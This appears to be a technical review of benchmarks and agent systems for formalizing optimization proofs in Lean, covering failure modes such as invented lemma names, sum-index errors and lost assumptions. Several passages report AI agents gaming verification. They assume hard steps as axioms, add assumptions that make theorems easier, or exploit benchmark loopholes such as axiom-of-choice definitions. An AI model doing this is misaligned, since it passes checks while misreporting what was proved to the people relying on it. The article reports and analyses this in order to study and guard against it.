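These figures already understate what AI systems can do on the benchmark. Two dedicated proving systems, each given eight hours per exercise, solved 62.5% and 71.5% of a random sample of 200 exercises. General-purpose models newer than the five in the table have also come out since May.

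### Written answers to the same exercises

The same five models also answered each exercise once in ordinary mathematical language, and a language model graded the answers. Between 70.0% and 83.8% of each model's answers were correct. Long and colleagues compare this range with the pass@32 scores in Lean, but pass@1 is the matching measure because each model answered only once. The best pass@1 score in Lean is 6.04%.

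Part of this large gap surely comes from the difficulty of writing Lean. The models had an argument but could not express it in terms that the library and type system accept. GPT-5.4's improvement when run as an agent supports this reading, because its mathematical knowledge was the same.

Some of the gap could have other causes. The grader passed an answer if its core reasoning was valid and led to the intended conclusion, so it may have let through missing cases that Lean would reject. Some of the Lean statements may also be false or much harder than the exercise, since language models wrote and reviewed them. The stronger dedicated system succeeded on 71.5% of the exercises, so this second problem can affect only a minority of them. It is harder to tell how lenient the grader was without having people check a sample of the written answers.

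### AMBER

The lowest scores come from AMBER, a benchmark that requires models to find a solution as well as prove something about it, as applied mathematicians often must. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark's 200 problems, 50 each from optimization, convex analysis, numerical algebra and probability. About half are standard course exercises, and the rest are at the level of PhD qualifying exams. People wrote the Lean versions, and at least two Lean experts reviewed each one.

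Some AMBER problems are ordinary theorems to prove. In the others, the model has to replace one `sorry` with a definition and another with a proof about it. For example, if the problem is to minimize $\frac12x^\top Ax-b^\top x$ for a positive definite matrix $A$, the model first has to define $x$ as a function of $A$ and $b$, ideally as $A^{-1}b$, and then prove that this $x$ is the minimizer. If it only had to prove that a minimizer exists, it could use a general compactness argument without computing it.

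The format doesn't fully close the loophole, because a model can use the axiom of choice to define $x$ as "some minimizer, if there is one". This definition also depends only on $A$ and $b$, and the model can then use the existence proof. Algorithm-design problems have a similar weakness. The model writes the update rule and proves a property of the resulting sequence. If that property is only that the function value never rises, the rule $x_{k+1}=x_k$ satisfies it.

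Despite these openings, all five models solved few problems. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 12 of the 200 problems (6.00%) at pass@16, GPT-5.1 solved 9, and the specialized provers Goedel Prover-32B and Kimina Prover-72B solved 8 each. No model solved any of the 100 hard problems. The best result in optimization was 3 of the 24 easy problems.

The paper concludes that general-purpose models consistently beat specialized provers, and suggests that training on proofs weakens a model's ability to follow multi-part instructions. That may be true, but the ranking is based on differences of one to four problems out of 200, and Goedel Prover tied for first place in optimization. The models are from late 2025, and none ran as an agent with access to Lean.

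The four benchmarks do not provide fully independent evidence. Chenyi Li and Zaiwen Wen, who worked on Optlib, also co-wrote OptBench, CAM-Bench and AMBER, and more than half of FormalML comes from Optlib. A model suited to this group's definitions and style of stating theorems would do well on several of the benchmarks.

### Gradient descent, Nesterov's method and ADMM

None of these scores measures how often a model proves a complete convergence theorem. FormalML comes closest to separating results for the three algorithms. In the 2026 conference version by Yang and colleagues, the gradient descent theorem yields 211 problems, Nesterov's method 528 and ADMM 1,016. These counts mainly reflect the length of the Optlib proofs. The 2025 version shows pass rates for each algorithm only in a chart, and the rates differ noticeably between areas.

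A model can also solve most of a proof's steps and still be unlikely to prove the theorem. If a proof had 20 steps and a model solved each independently with probability 65%, it would complete the proof about once in 5,500 tries. In practice, failures cluster on a few hard steps, which a person or a more persistent system can work on.

SITA's completion rates were lowest for ADMM and highest for Nesterov's method. Li and colleagues supplied the general convergence theorems, so these rates do not measure the ability to prove those theorems. The rates are also weak evidence because each algorithm had only seven to nine test problems.

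*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system of agents that formalized 20 research papers in optimization, including the five-page 1983 paper in which Nesterov introduced his method. The agents had a supporting library that another AI system had built from part of a convex analysis textbook. For the Nesterov paper, they wrote both the formal statements and the proofs, a total of 2,107 lines of Lean, and expert reviewers found all 16 statements faithful to the paper. One success isn't enough to estimate a completion rate. The run used 47.9 million tokens, about 24 times as many as GPT-5.4 used as an agent on an average CAM-Bench exercise.

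## Proof steps that fail

*MathAdv* (2026), a study of models that prove theorems in Lean, reports that failed proofs often begin with a reasonable idea and look like valid code, but break because a step is missing, a tactic doesn't suit the goal, a cited lemma doesn't exist, or the script repeats itself without progress. Models also make mathematical mistakes. *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark in category theory, describes a model that had to show that something exists and chose an empty category as its example, which left it with a false statement to prove.

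### Lemmas that don't exist

Mathlib's theorem names describe what the theorems state, so a model that knows the mathematics can guess a plausible name, but the guess is often wrong. For the AMBER benchmark, Yang and colleagues classified 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1 and found that 47.3% came from using theorems or definitions that don't exist. One such theorem was `convexHull_eq_sInter`. Mathlib's actual lemma, `convexHull_eq_iInter`, describes the convex hull of a set as the intersection of all convex sets containing it. The names differ by one letter, and a library search would probably have found the right one.

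An example from CAM-Bench looks like the same mistake but may need a different repair. The theorem was that a convex differentiable function has a monotone gradient, meaning that $\langle\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y),x-y\rangle\ge0$. As Long and colleagues report, the model cited `monotoneOn_gradient`, which doesn't exist. Mathlib has `monotoneOn_deriv` for functions of one variable, and this may have suggested the name. If the library has no version for gradients under any name, searching won't help and the model has to prove one. The proof is short once the tangent inequality is available:

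```lean
theorem grad_mono {E : Type*} [NormedAddCommGroup E]
    [InnerProductSpace ℝ E] (f : E → ℝ) (g : E → E)
    (tangent : ∀ x y, f x + inner ℝ (g x) (y - x) ≤ f y) (x y : E) :
    0 ≤ inner ℝ (g x - g y) (x - y) := by
  have h1 := tangent x y
  have h2 := tangent y x
  simp only [inner_sub_left, inner_sub_right] at h1 h2 ⊢
  linarith
```

The hypothesis `tangent` is itself a theorem about convex functions that Optlib had to supply. Without Optlib, this one invented name takes the place of two missing bridge lemmas.

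In another CAM-Bench failure, the model had to prove that a matrix $J$ has full column rank exactly when $J^{\!\top}J$ is positive definite. It cited `Matrix.rank_transpose_mul_self_eq_card_iff_posDef`, an invented name that restates the whole theorem. A real proof has three steps. Positive definiteness means $\|Jx\|^2>0$ for every $x\ne0$, which means that $J$ maps only zero to zero, which means that its rank equals its number of columns. The last step uses the rank–nullity theorem. Each step also has to match Mathlib's definitions of rank and positive definiteness.

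A name that works in one version of Mathlib may also fail in the next. OptProver's scripts, written for Lean 4.10, use `div_le_iff`, which Mathlib has since replaced with `div_le_iff₀`. Theorem statements can have the same problem. In *MathCoPilot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models two theorems from numerical analysis that GPT-5.4 had translated into Lean code that was incompatible with the installed version. Three of the models, including GPT-5.4, failed on both. Claude Opus 4.7 adapted the statements and finished both proofs, but took the deeper analytic facts as axioms.

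### Vectors and matrices

A tactic that works for numbers may not work for vectors. An example is the FormalML step that replaces $(a+b)z$ by $1z$ in the ADMM proof. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Kimina-Prover explained the algebra correctly and at length, then tried to finish with `linarith`. That tactic proves an equation by proving an inequality in each direction, and vectors have no such ordering. Substitution is enough:

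```lean
example {F : Type*} [AddCommGroup F] [Module ℝ F] (a b : ℝ) (w z : F)
    (hab : a + b = 1) (h : w = (a + b) • z) : w = (1 : ℝ) • z := by
  rwa [hab] at h
```

Dimensions cause similar trouble because Lean makes them part of a vector's type. Vectors with `n + 1` and `1 + n` entries have different types, so Lean won't add them without a conversion, although the difference doesn't matter on paper.

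### Subgradients, infinite values and new definitions

Convergence proofs for proximal methods often contain a step like this: since $x$ minimizes $f+h$, there are subgradients $u\in\partial f(x)$ and $v\in\partial h(x)$ with $u+v=0$. This step relies on the Moreau–Rockafellar sum rule, which holds only under certain conditions. Without them, the step can fail even when both functions are convex. Let $f(x)=-\sqrt x$ for $x\ge0$ and $\infty$ otherwise, and let $h(x)=0$ for $x\le0$ and $\infty$ otherwise. Their sum is finite only at zero, so zero is the minimizer. But the slope of $f$ tends to $-\infty$ as $x$ approaches zero from the right, so $f$ has no subgradient at zero and no such $u$ exists. A model that treats subgradients like gradients will apply the sum rule without proving its conditions, and Lean will leave them as open goals.

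Ordinary algebra can fail when values are infinite. In Lean's extended reals, the telescoping sum $(d_0-d_1)+(d_1-d_2)$ need not equal $d_0-d_2$. With $d_0=d_2=0$ and $d_1=\infty$, the sum is $-\infty+\infty$, which Mathlib defines as $-\infty$. A proof therefore has to treat infinite values separately. OptProver's proof of $a+\sup f=\sup(a+f)$ first split into cases by whether $a$ was finite or infinite, then handled the empty set separately from nonempty sets.

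New definitions also cause failures because Mathlib has no lemmas about them. Li and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of whole-proof models to this. These models don't see the intermediate goals, so they often fail to replace a new term with its definition, and then no library lemma matches. For example, one theorem states that at a KKT point the objective equals the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus the sum of each constraint function times its Lagrange multiplier. OptProver's script first unfolds both definitions. It then has to show that this sum is zero, which holds because in each term either the constraint function or its multiplier is zero.

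A proximal step needs the same treatment. According to an OptBench problem, if $z$ is the proximal point of $f(u)+\frac l2\|u-a\|^2$ at $x$, then it is also the proximal point of $\frac1{l+1}f$ at $\frac{x+la}{l+1}$. On paper, one completes the square, but in Lean the prover has to unfold `prox_prop` into an inequality for every competing point $u$, complete the square on both sides, cancel a constant and divide by $l+1$. With $f(u)=|u|$, $l=1$, $a=0$ and $x=4$, both descriptions give $z=1.5$.

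*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) provides more general evidence. It tested 14 models on 50 competition problems and 50 problems from miniCTX, a benchmark that introduces new definitions and lemmas before each theorem. The share of syntax errors was 10.7 percentage points higher on miniCTX, and invented lemmas were also more common.

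### Sums

Some errors in sums involve only notation. During the construction of CAM-Bench, a model wrote a sum over a set `S` using the older `in` syntax. Lean reported an unexpected token, and the model fixed the line on its next attempt.

Index errors can be harder to see. The textbook sum $\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_{i-1}-d_i)$ equals $d_0-d_n$. If a model copies the summand but sums over `Finset.range n`, the index runs from 0 to $n-1$. The first term is then zero, because `0 - 1` is `0` in Lean's natural numbers, and the last term is missing. For positive $n$, the total is therefore $d_0-d_{n-1}$. The code compiles, and the error shows up only when a later step needs $d_n$.

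Mathlib has lemmas for telescoping sums, but the goal has to match them exactly. Here the constant `c` must come out first:

```lean
example (c : ℝ) (d : ℕ → ℝ) (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, c * (d i - d (i + 1)) = c * (d 0 - d n) := by
  rw [← Finset.mul_sum, Finset.sum_range_sub']
```

Telescoping a sum of terms `d i - d (i + 1)` requires the lemma `Finset.sum_range_sub'`. The rewrite fails with `Finset.sum_range_sub`, without the prime, because that lemma is about `d (i + 1) - d i`. Reordering sums can also fail, because `Finset.sum_comm` exchanges two sums only if the inner range is the same for every outer index. For a triangular sum, such as one over all $i\le t<n$, the prover needs a different lemma and a proof that both orders cover the same pairs.

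Splitting an infinite sum into two can fail in Lean because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. For example, let $a_n=\frac1{n+1}$ and $b_n=2^{-n}-\frac1{n+1}$ for $n\ge0$. The sum of $a_n+b_n$ is 2, but in Lean the separate sums are both 0. The step therefore requires proofs that both parts converge.

A finite sum always splits correctly, but the split can still lead the proof astray, as in Li and colleagues' inequality $\sum_i(u_i\ln(u_i/v_i)-u_i+v_i)\ge0$ for positive $u_i$ and $v_i$. Each term is nonnegative by itself. For every $s>0$, $\ln s\ge1-\frac1s$, and setting $s=u_i/v_i$ and multiplying by $u_i$ gives $u_i\ln(u_i/v_i)\ge u_i-v_i$. A Lean proof can follow this argument term by term:

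```lean
theorem sum_log_nonneg {n : ℕ} (u v : Fin n → ℝ)
    (hu : ∀ i, 0 < u i) (hv : ∀ i, 0 < v i) :
    0 ≤ ∑ i, (u i * Real.log (u i / v i) - u i + v i) := by
  apply Finset.sum_nonneg
  intro i _
  have h := Real.one_sub_inv_le_log_of_pos (div_pos (hu i) (hv i))
  rw [inv_div] at h
  have e : v i / u i * u i = v i := div_mul_cancel₀ _ (hu i).ne'
  nlinarith [mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left h (hu i).le]
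```

Suppose a prover begins with these two lines instead:

```lean
  rw [Finset.sum_add_distrib]
  apply add_nonneg
```

The first line separates $\sum_i v_i$ from the rest. The second requires a separate proof that each part is nonnegative. This is easy for $\sum_i v_i$ but impossible for the other part, which is negative when there is a single term with $u=1$ and $v=2$. Lean reports no error because a proof may replace a goal with stronger ones.

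Strictly speaking, the second line makes the proof impossible to complete. Li and colleagues attribute this to the split, but after the first line the goal is still true, and a prover could merge the sums again.

A blanket rule against splitting would block other proofs. One FormalML step about the lasso has to derive

$$\Bigl|\mu\sum_i(|y_i|-|x_i|)\Bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{from}\quad\Bigl|\mu\sum_i|y_i|-\mu\sum_i|x_i|\Bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

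Splitting the sum turns the goal into the hypothesis. The prover STP found a short proof without help. After it received a list of candidate lemmas, several on unrelated subjects such as ordinal numbers, it attempted a longer proof and failed. The failed proof includes the equation $|\mu(|y_i|-|x_i|)|=\mu|y_i-x_i|$, which is false for $y_i=1$ and $x_i=-1$.

### Long chains

Without feedback, small error rates compound. A model that got each line right 99% of the time would complete the 7,384 lines of the AutoOPT development only about once in $10^{32}$ tries. Whole-proof generators show this kind of decline. STP's success rate on FormalML's three-line segments corresponds to about 82% per line. At that rate it would solve 37% of five-line segments, which is slightly more than it did.

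An agent still finished the AutoOPT development, because the calculation doesn't apply to systems that can repair their errors. If Lean identifies each bad line and the agent gets three independent tries at each line, a line fails only once in a million, and all 7,384 lines succeed with probability 99.3%. But repeated tries aren't really independent. If one line in a thousand requires something the agent cannot do at all, the chance of avoiding every such line is 37% over 1,000 lines and 0.06% over 7,384. To finish a long proof, an agent has to find ways around hard steps, for example by proving a missing lemma or changing the plan. Lean's error messages also don't identify legal steps that lead nowhere, like the split above.

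Feedback can even reduce the number of problems a model solves. Klingner and colleagues gave each model either 32 independent attempts or up to 32 rounds of repair. Of the 50 miniCTX problems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 more with repair than with independent attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash solved 12 fewer. Averaged over all models, the score was 1.4 points lower with repair. Klingner and colleagues suspect that smaller models lose track of earlier errors when messages are long. However, each repair prompt contained only the latest attempt and its errors, so a long history can't have filled the model's context. Another possible explanation is that a model repairing a bad proof keeps the same bad plan, whereas 32 independent attempts try several plans.

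In a long proof, a model can also lose an assumption when it moves a step into a helper lemma. The last step of the gradient descent bound drops the final distance from the telescoped sum. A model might write:

```lean
lemma drop_last (c d₀ dₙ : ℝ) (hd : 0 ≤ dₙ) :
    c * (d₀ - dₙ) ≤ c * d₀ := by
  sorry
```

In the main proof, $c$ is $L/2$, which is nonnegative, but the lemma doesn't assume $c \ge 0$. The lemma is false for $c=-1$, $d_0=0$ and $d_n=1$. The main proof still compiles when it uses the lemma, so the development appears complete except for one `sorry`. The fix is to add the assumption to the lemma and supply it wherever the main proof uses the lemma. A model that keeps trying to prove the lemma as written can use up its whole budget.

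### Error profiles in other Lean studies

Studies of Lean proofs in other fields found many of the same errors in different proportions. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), for example, covers proofs about software.

| Study | Models | Errors or failures counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (AMBER) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3,189 error messages | 47.3% nonexistent names |
| *VeriSoftBench* | Gemini 3 Pro, with repair | First error for each of 296 unproved theorems | 49.3% unknown names, 15.2% type mismatches, 10.8% unfinished goals |
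| Klingner and colleagues | 14 models | All errors on two benchmarks | 54.7% misused tactics, syntax errors, unfinished goals or failed generations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three general models | 96 failed attempts | 44% leftover `sorry` |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. One bad name can produce several error messages, and counting only the first error favors the kinds that stop Lean early. Models also differ in what they write when they can't prove a step. In FormalML's optimization half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with long reasoning left a `sorry` in about 11% of its attempts. Goedel-Prover never did, but 90% of its attempts contained errors. Klingner and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often wrote `sorry` or an equivalent on difficult problems, while Gemini 3 Flash rarely did and sometimes kept adding tactics after it had finished the proof. A study may therefore record the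 same difficulty as an invented lemma for one model and an unfinished proof for another.

Convergence proofs depend on sequences and series, where results were poor in the first half of 2026. In *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, including sequences and series, and found that invented Mathlib names and incomplete proofs caused most failures. Zhang and colleagues had three models attempt problems from seven areas, both directly and after writing an ordinary proof. Writing the ordinary proof first doubled the number of successes overall, from 10 to 20 out of 63, but all 18 attempts on sequences and series failed with either method. Those attempts covered only three problems, so they don't establish a general rate.

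Zhang and colleagues then applied their full system to 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed. The system splits a proof into a graph of small claims, which a mathematician can inspect and redirect. It proved ten, including one of the two on sequences and series. But one of the ten, an integral, needed a corrected statement. The benchmark's answer rounds an exponent from about 3.9807 to 3.98, which makes the claimed asymptotic formula false and therefore impossible to prove. All six earlier attempts at that problem had ended in `sorry`.

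### Failures that remain for agents

Long and colleagues compared the failures of single models on CAM-Bench with those of M2F and Aristotle, the two dedicated proving systems that had eight hours per exercise. They sorted the causes into three groups. Library failures are invented names, missing bridge lemmas and missing theory. Representation failures involve types, dimensions, conversions and side conditions. Long-range control failures are missing or unfinished helper lemmas and lost or abandoned plans.

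| Type of failure | Single models | M2F (57 failures) | Aristotle (75 failures) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Library | 72.6% | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| Representation | 50.8% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Long-range control | 71.5% | 68.4% | 69.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one failure can have several labels. On average, a failed single-model proof has almost two. The columns also have different denominators. The first pools failed proof blocks from five models, and an exercise can have several blocks. The other two count whole exercises that a stronger system couldn't solve.

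Agents considerably reduced both long-range and library failures, and library failures somewhat more, even though the share of failures that involve long-range control stays near 70%. The single models failed on 86% of exercises on average. If blocks failed at the same rate, long-range failures would affect about 61% of all blocks. M2F had them on 39 of its 200 exercises, or 19.5%. By the same rough calculation, library failures fell from 62% to 15.5%.

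Extra time yielded few additional proofs. M2F found 142 of its 143 proofs within four hours, and Aristotle found 116 of its 125.

A strong agent can now usually fix syntax errors, wrong names for existing lemmas and isolated type mismatches, given enough attempts, by reading the error, searching the library and trying again. The finished developments by AutoOPT and ProofLoom contain thousands of lines of sums, inequalities and type conversions that Lean accepted. Agents still have more trouble with missing theory and long chains of lemmas.

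One of Aristotle's failures shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. The task was to prove that Newton's method converges linearly to a multiple root at zero. Write $f(x)=x^mg(x)$ with $g(0)\ne0$. Dividing Newton's update by $x_k$ gives

$$\frac{x_{k+1}}{x_k}=1-\frac{x_k^{m-1}g(x_k)}{f'(x_k)}.$$

If the fraction on the right tends to $1/m$, each step eventually multiplies the error by about $1-1/m$. For $f(x)=x^2$, each step halves the error. Aristotle proved several helper lemmas, including the update formula, but not the limit.

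Long and colleagues present this as a typical loss of long-range control, but the missing lemma may be false. The theorem assumes only that $f$ has a continuous derivative near zero, which isn't enough unless the definition of a multiple root also restricts $g'$. For $f(x)=x^2+x^3\sin(1/x)$, with $f(0)=0$, the derivative is continuous and $m=2$, yet the fraction keeps moving between about $\frac13$ and 1 as $x$ approaches zero. If the definition allows such functions, the lemma is false and Aristotle could not have proved it with any amount of planning.

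## Agents that formalize whole algorithms, papers and textbooks

If a statement on CAM-Bench is false, a prover can only fail, because the rules forbid changing the statement. An agent that formalizes a whole paper writes its own statements, so it can correct a bad one, but it can also make a theorem easier to prove than the original. M2F, ProofLoom and Paper2Lean, three systems from 2026 that formalize optimization theory, share a basic loop. They differ most in what an agent may change once proving has started.

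### From a paper to frozen statements

*Paper2Lean* sets out the loop in the most detail. An extraction agent reads the paper and writes one record for each definition, algorithm, lemma and theorem. The record contains the statement, the written proof if there is one, and a list of the items it depends on. Take the 2009 paper in which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle introduced FISTA, an accelerated proximal gradient method. One chain of records begins with the problem of minimizing $f+g$, where $f$ is smooth and $g$ may have kinks. It continues with the proximal step $p_L(y)$ and then with a lemma: $z=p_L(y)$ exactly when some subgradient $\gamma$ of $g$ at $z$ satisfies

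$$\nabla f(y)+L(z-y)+\gamma=0.$$

The algorithm and its convergence theorem come last. The agent also writes records for unnumbered items in a paper, such as a construction used without a definition or an assumption that holds for a whole section.

Paper2Lean rejects cycles in the dependency graph, so it can sort the items into layers in which each item depends only on earlier layers. Several agents can then work on the same layer in parallel.

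For each item, an agent searches the library for existing definitions and writes a formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. A checking agent compares the statement with the source and sends any objections to a repair agent, until it has none left. The system then *freezes* the statement, which means that agents may no longer change it. A small example shows why:

```lean
lemma two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
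  sorry

theorem sq_sum_le (a b : ℝ) : (a + b) ^ 2 ≤ 2 * a ^ 2 + 2 * b ^ 2 := by
  rw [add_sq]
  linarith [two_mul_le a b]
```

One agent can prove the lemma while another uses it to prove the theorem, as long as the lemma's statement stays the same. If the first agent weakened the statement to `2 * a * b ≤ 2 * (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2)`, the theorem's proof would fail.

Proving starts with a planner, which reads the written proof and divides it into steps. Another agent states helper lemmas for these steps, and a prover tries to fill in the proofs. Failed attempts go back to the planner with a diagnosis. The helper lemmas stay outside the graph, so revising one doesn't affect other items.

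The system needs a rule for reopening frozen statements, because better planning won't help if one turns out to be false or too weak for a later proof.

### M2F and two textbooks

*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits the loop into two stages to avoid revising statements. The first stage goes through a document in order and adds statements until the whole project compiles, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. In the evaluation, a domain expert then compared each theorem statement with its source and would have excluded any that failed this check. The second stage works only on the proofs.

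M2F uses language models to propose edits and a mechanical rule to choose which ones to keep. In the second stage, it counts the compilation errors and remaining placeholders in a file. It keeps an edit that reduces the number of errors, or one that reduces the number of placeholders without changing the number of errors. Otherwise, it restores the old file.

The file above has no errors and one placeholder. Replacing `sorry` with `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]` removes the placeholder, so M2F would keep that edit. It would discard an edit that splits the lemma into two unproved lemmas, even if the split is sensible, because that raises the number of placeholders to two. An agent therefore has to add a helper lemma and its proof in the same edit. This rule restricts the agent, but it stops thousands of edits from gradually breaking a project.

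M2F formalized 479 pages in about three weeks, producing 153,853 lines of Lean.

| Source | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page | Proofs completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lebl, *Real Analysis* | 312 | 34,327 | 110 | 339 of 339 |
| Rockafellar, *Convex Analysis* | 140 | 105,682 | 755 | 499 of 499 |
| Research-paper sections | 27 | 13,844 | 513 | 37 of 37 |

Convex analysis took almost seven times as many lines per page as real analysis, probably because Mathlib already covers much of the latter. All the statements passed the expert's comparison, so the count stayed at 875 proofs.

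Much of M2F's completion rate comes from retrying. It can try ten edits under one proof plan and go through 21 plans before it stops. On a sample from the convex analysis book, a single attempt completed 63.94% of the proofs, one plan with retries completed 90.91%, and the full procedure completed all of them. The corresponding figures for the research-paper sections are harder to trust. A version guided only by Lean's error messages scored 13.85% there, which would require at least 65 proofs, but the table above has 37.

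M2F also proved 96 of the 100 theorems in FATE-H, an algebra benchmark, compared with 80 for the strongest earlier prover in the comparison. One of the remaining four was unprovable because its statement was inconsistent. Several language models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had reviewed that statement without detecting the inconsistency.

### M2F and Aristotle with an eight-hour limit

M2F lacks some of its usual advantages on CAM-Bench, because the exercises come without the textbook proofs it normally reads and someone else has already set the statements. On the random sample of 200 exercises, M2F solved 143 and Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, solved 125. Long and colleagues break down the results by run time.

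| Length of run | M2F runs | Solved | Aristotle runs | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 30 minutes | 107 | 102 (95.3%) | 39 | 37 (94.9%) |
| 30–60 minutes | 17 | 17 (100%) | 42 | 35 (83.3%) |
| 1–2 hours | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 35 | 26 (74.3%) |
| 2–4 hours | 12 | 8 (66.7%) | 32 | 18 (56.2%) |
| 4–8 hours | 4 | 1 (25.0%) | 26 | 9 (34.6%) |
| Over 8 hours | 42 | 0 | 26 | 0 |

Success falls with solving time mainly because harder exercises take longer, so the percentages don't measure the value of an extra hour. The outcomes of runs still going at a given moment are a better guide. After 30 minutes, M2F had 93 exercises left and went on to solve 41 of them, all but one within four hours. After four hours, Aristotle had 52 left and went on to solve nine. The zeros in the last row are there because the rules count any run over eight hours as a failure, so they don't show what a longer limit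 would have achieved.

M2F exceeded the time limit in 42 of its 57 failures, compared with only 26 of 75 for Aristotle. Aristotle's other 49 failed runs ended earlier without a valid proof, and restarting them with the time left might have raised its score.

Zaiwen Wen is the corresponding author of both the M2F and CAM-Bench papers, so M2F may suit the benchmark's style. The gap of 18 exercises is too small to show which system is better at applied mathematics in general.

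### ProofLoom: theory on demand

M2F (Zichen Wang et al.) follows the order of the book, while ProofLoom (Feiming Wang et al.) starts from the main theorem. ProofLoom takes as input a published algorithm, its main theorem and the written proof. It writes a Lean model of the algorithm and states the theorem while much of the supporting theory is still missing. It then tries to prove the theorem and uses the steps where the proof gets stuck to decide what to build next. A Lean model that cannot support the proof should therefore fail early, before a large library depends on it.

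One of its tasks was a theorem about sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters at which the loss stays low under small perturbations. The proof needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between a Gaussian centered at the parameter vector $w$ and one centered at zero. In $d$ dimensions, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $v$, it is

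$$\frac12\left(\frac{d\sigma^2+\|w\|^2}{v}-d+d\log\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A theorem with this formula was available, but it applied to vectors written in coordinates, whereas the SAM model used an abstract space. ProofLoom's first attempt to connect them failed because the model allowed any collection of sets in the abstract space to count as measurable, even one unrelated to the space's geometry. Changing to coordinates therefore might not preserve probabilities. ProofLoom added a condition to the model requiring the measurable sets to be compatible with the geometry. It then proved that the change of coordinates preserves the Gaussians and their KL divergence, so the formula applied. Someone building a general library in advance could easily have left out this connecting result.

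Changing the model is risky, because an agent that can't prove a step can always assume it instead. ProofLoom requires a *signature contract* for each change. The contract lists the affected declarations, the source passage that supports the change, and the facts that the new version needs but that the source derives rather than assumes. Call the set of those facts $D$. Let $P$ be the claims with finished proofs, $O$ the recorded open tasks and $A$ the newly added assumptions. The contract then requires

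$$D\subseteq P\cup O\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\cap A=\varnothing.$$

A derived fact may be left unproved temporarily but may not become an assumption. A language model acting as Judge reads the cited passages and rejects changes that break this rule or weaken the theorem. Two more agents supervise the proofs. Planner expands the published argument into intermediate claims, and Audit traces which lemmas the Lean proof uses to find missing links and unneeded branches.

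### ProofLoom's ratings

Wang and colleagues compared ProofLoom with six other systems on 15 tasks. Ten tasks were algorithms from Lan's textbook, and five came from research papers (AMSGrad, STORM, SPIDER, PAGE and SAM). Two of the other systems were versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "Raw Codex" uses a direct prompt, and the "Goals" version uses Codex's built-in workflow of that name. The other four, OpenGauss, LeanMarathon, Trellis and Archon, manage long Lean projects. All seven systems used GPT-5.5 and had up to 48 hours per task.

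A human reviewer and a language model independently rated each anonymized development from 1 to 7. A second human expert decided when they disagreed.

| System | Textbook tasks (10) | Research-paper tasks (5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw Codex | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Raw Codex (Goals) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| OpenGauss | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| LeanMarathon | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Trellis | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Archon | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| ProofLoom | 6.3 | 6.4 |

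The difference between 5 and 6 matters most on this scale, because a development that assumes a central step of the proof can't be rated above 5. A 6 requires a faithful algorithm and theorem and a complete proof of the main argument, with only local defects, and a 7 also requires the full scope of the source. Archon's average is therefore about the rating for developments that look right but leave one important step unproved, while ProofLoom's typical development proves such steps.

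Some of the margin comes from a library rather than from the loop. As ProofLoom finishes a development, it generalizes the reusable lemmas and stores them in SOptLib for later tasks, along with notes on modeling decisions and failed proof routes. For the five research papers, Wang and colleagues froze the library after the textbook tasks, so it contained no lemmas from the papers, though it covered much of the same theory. They also automatically approved every request for human input from the other systems, which may have hurt any system that relies on such input. They had developed the prompts on a few of the textbook tasks, but the prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gap because the margin was similar on the research papers, although five tasks are not many.

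### What the Judge and the audits contribute

Wang and colleagues collected 43 obstructions from ProofLoom's past work to test the system's parts separately. In 29 of them, the Lean model didn't fit the proof, and in the other 14, a claim was false or lacked an assumption. For each obstruction, they restarted the full system and two reduced versions from the same point. Reviewers judged whether each version had found the cause and proposed a repair faithful to the source.

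| Version | Faithful repair | Partial | Wrong repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Without Judge | 29 | 8 | 6 |
| Without Planner and Audit | 29 | 13 | 1 |

Consistent with the design, the system made more unsound changes without the Judge and got stuck more often without Planner and Audit. But the numbers are small. Even if the five additional wrong repairs all fell on cases that the full system had handled without error, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06. A "faithful repair" here also means only a correct diagnosis and direction, so the convergence proof might still have been far from complete.

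One of the 43 cases was the method from Lan's textbook that stores a gradient for each component. The full system added the missing condition on the initial gradients and proved by induction that each update preserves it. Without the Judge, the system proved some of the same lemmas but also added a restriction on which earlier subproblems the theorem covers, and this restriction doesn't follow from the book's assumptions. Without Planner and Audit, it detected a mismatch in the domain but left the initial gradients arbitrary.

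ProofLoom has finished 33 developments, including the 15 benchmark tasks. They contain 490,693 lines of Lean with no `sorry`, not counting the 109,634 lines of SOptLib. Formalizing the publications also exposed errors in several of them. The Judge is a language model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated mistakes by such reviewers could make a theorem deviate from its source.

### Twenty papers and two billion tokens

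Paper2Lean has a looser rule for reopening statements. If repeated plans fail and the planner identifies a missing assumption, the system may add it. This helps when a paper leaves an assumption implicit, but it also lets an agent avoid a hard proof by assuming more. Human reviewers later found that 21 of 494 statements were unfaithful.

All 20 papers the team tried resulted in complete projects without `sorry`, totaling 110,910 lines. They include the Beck and Teboulle paper and Nesterov's 1983 paper. Most of the others also concern accelerated methods or related differential equations, so the test covers a fairly narrow part of optimization.

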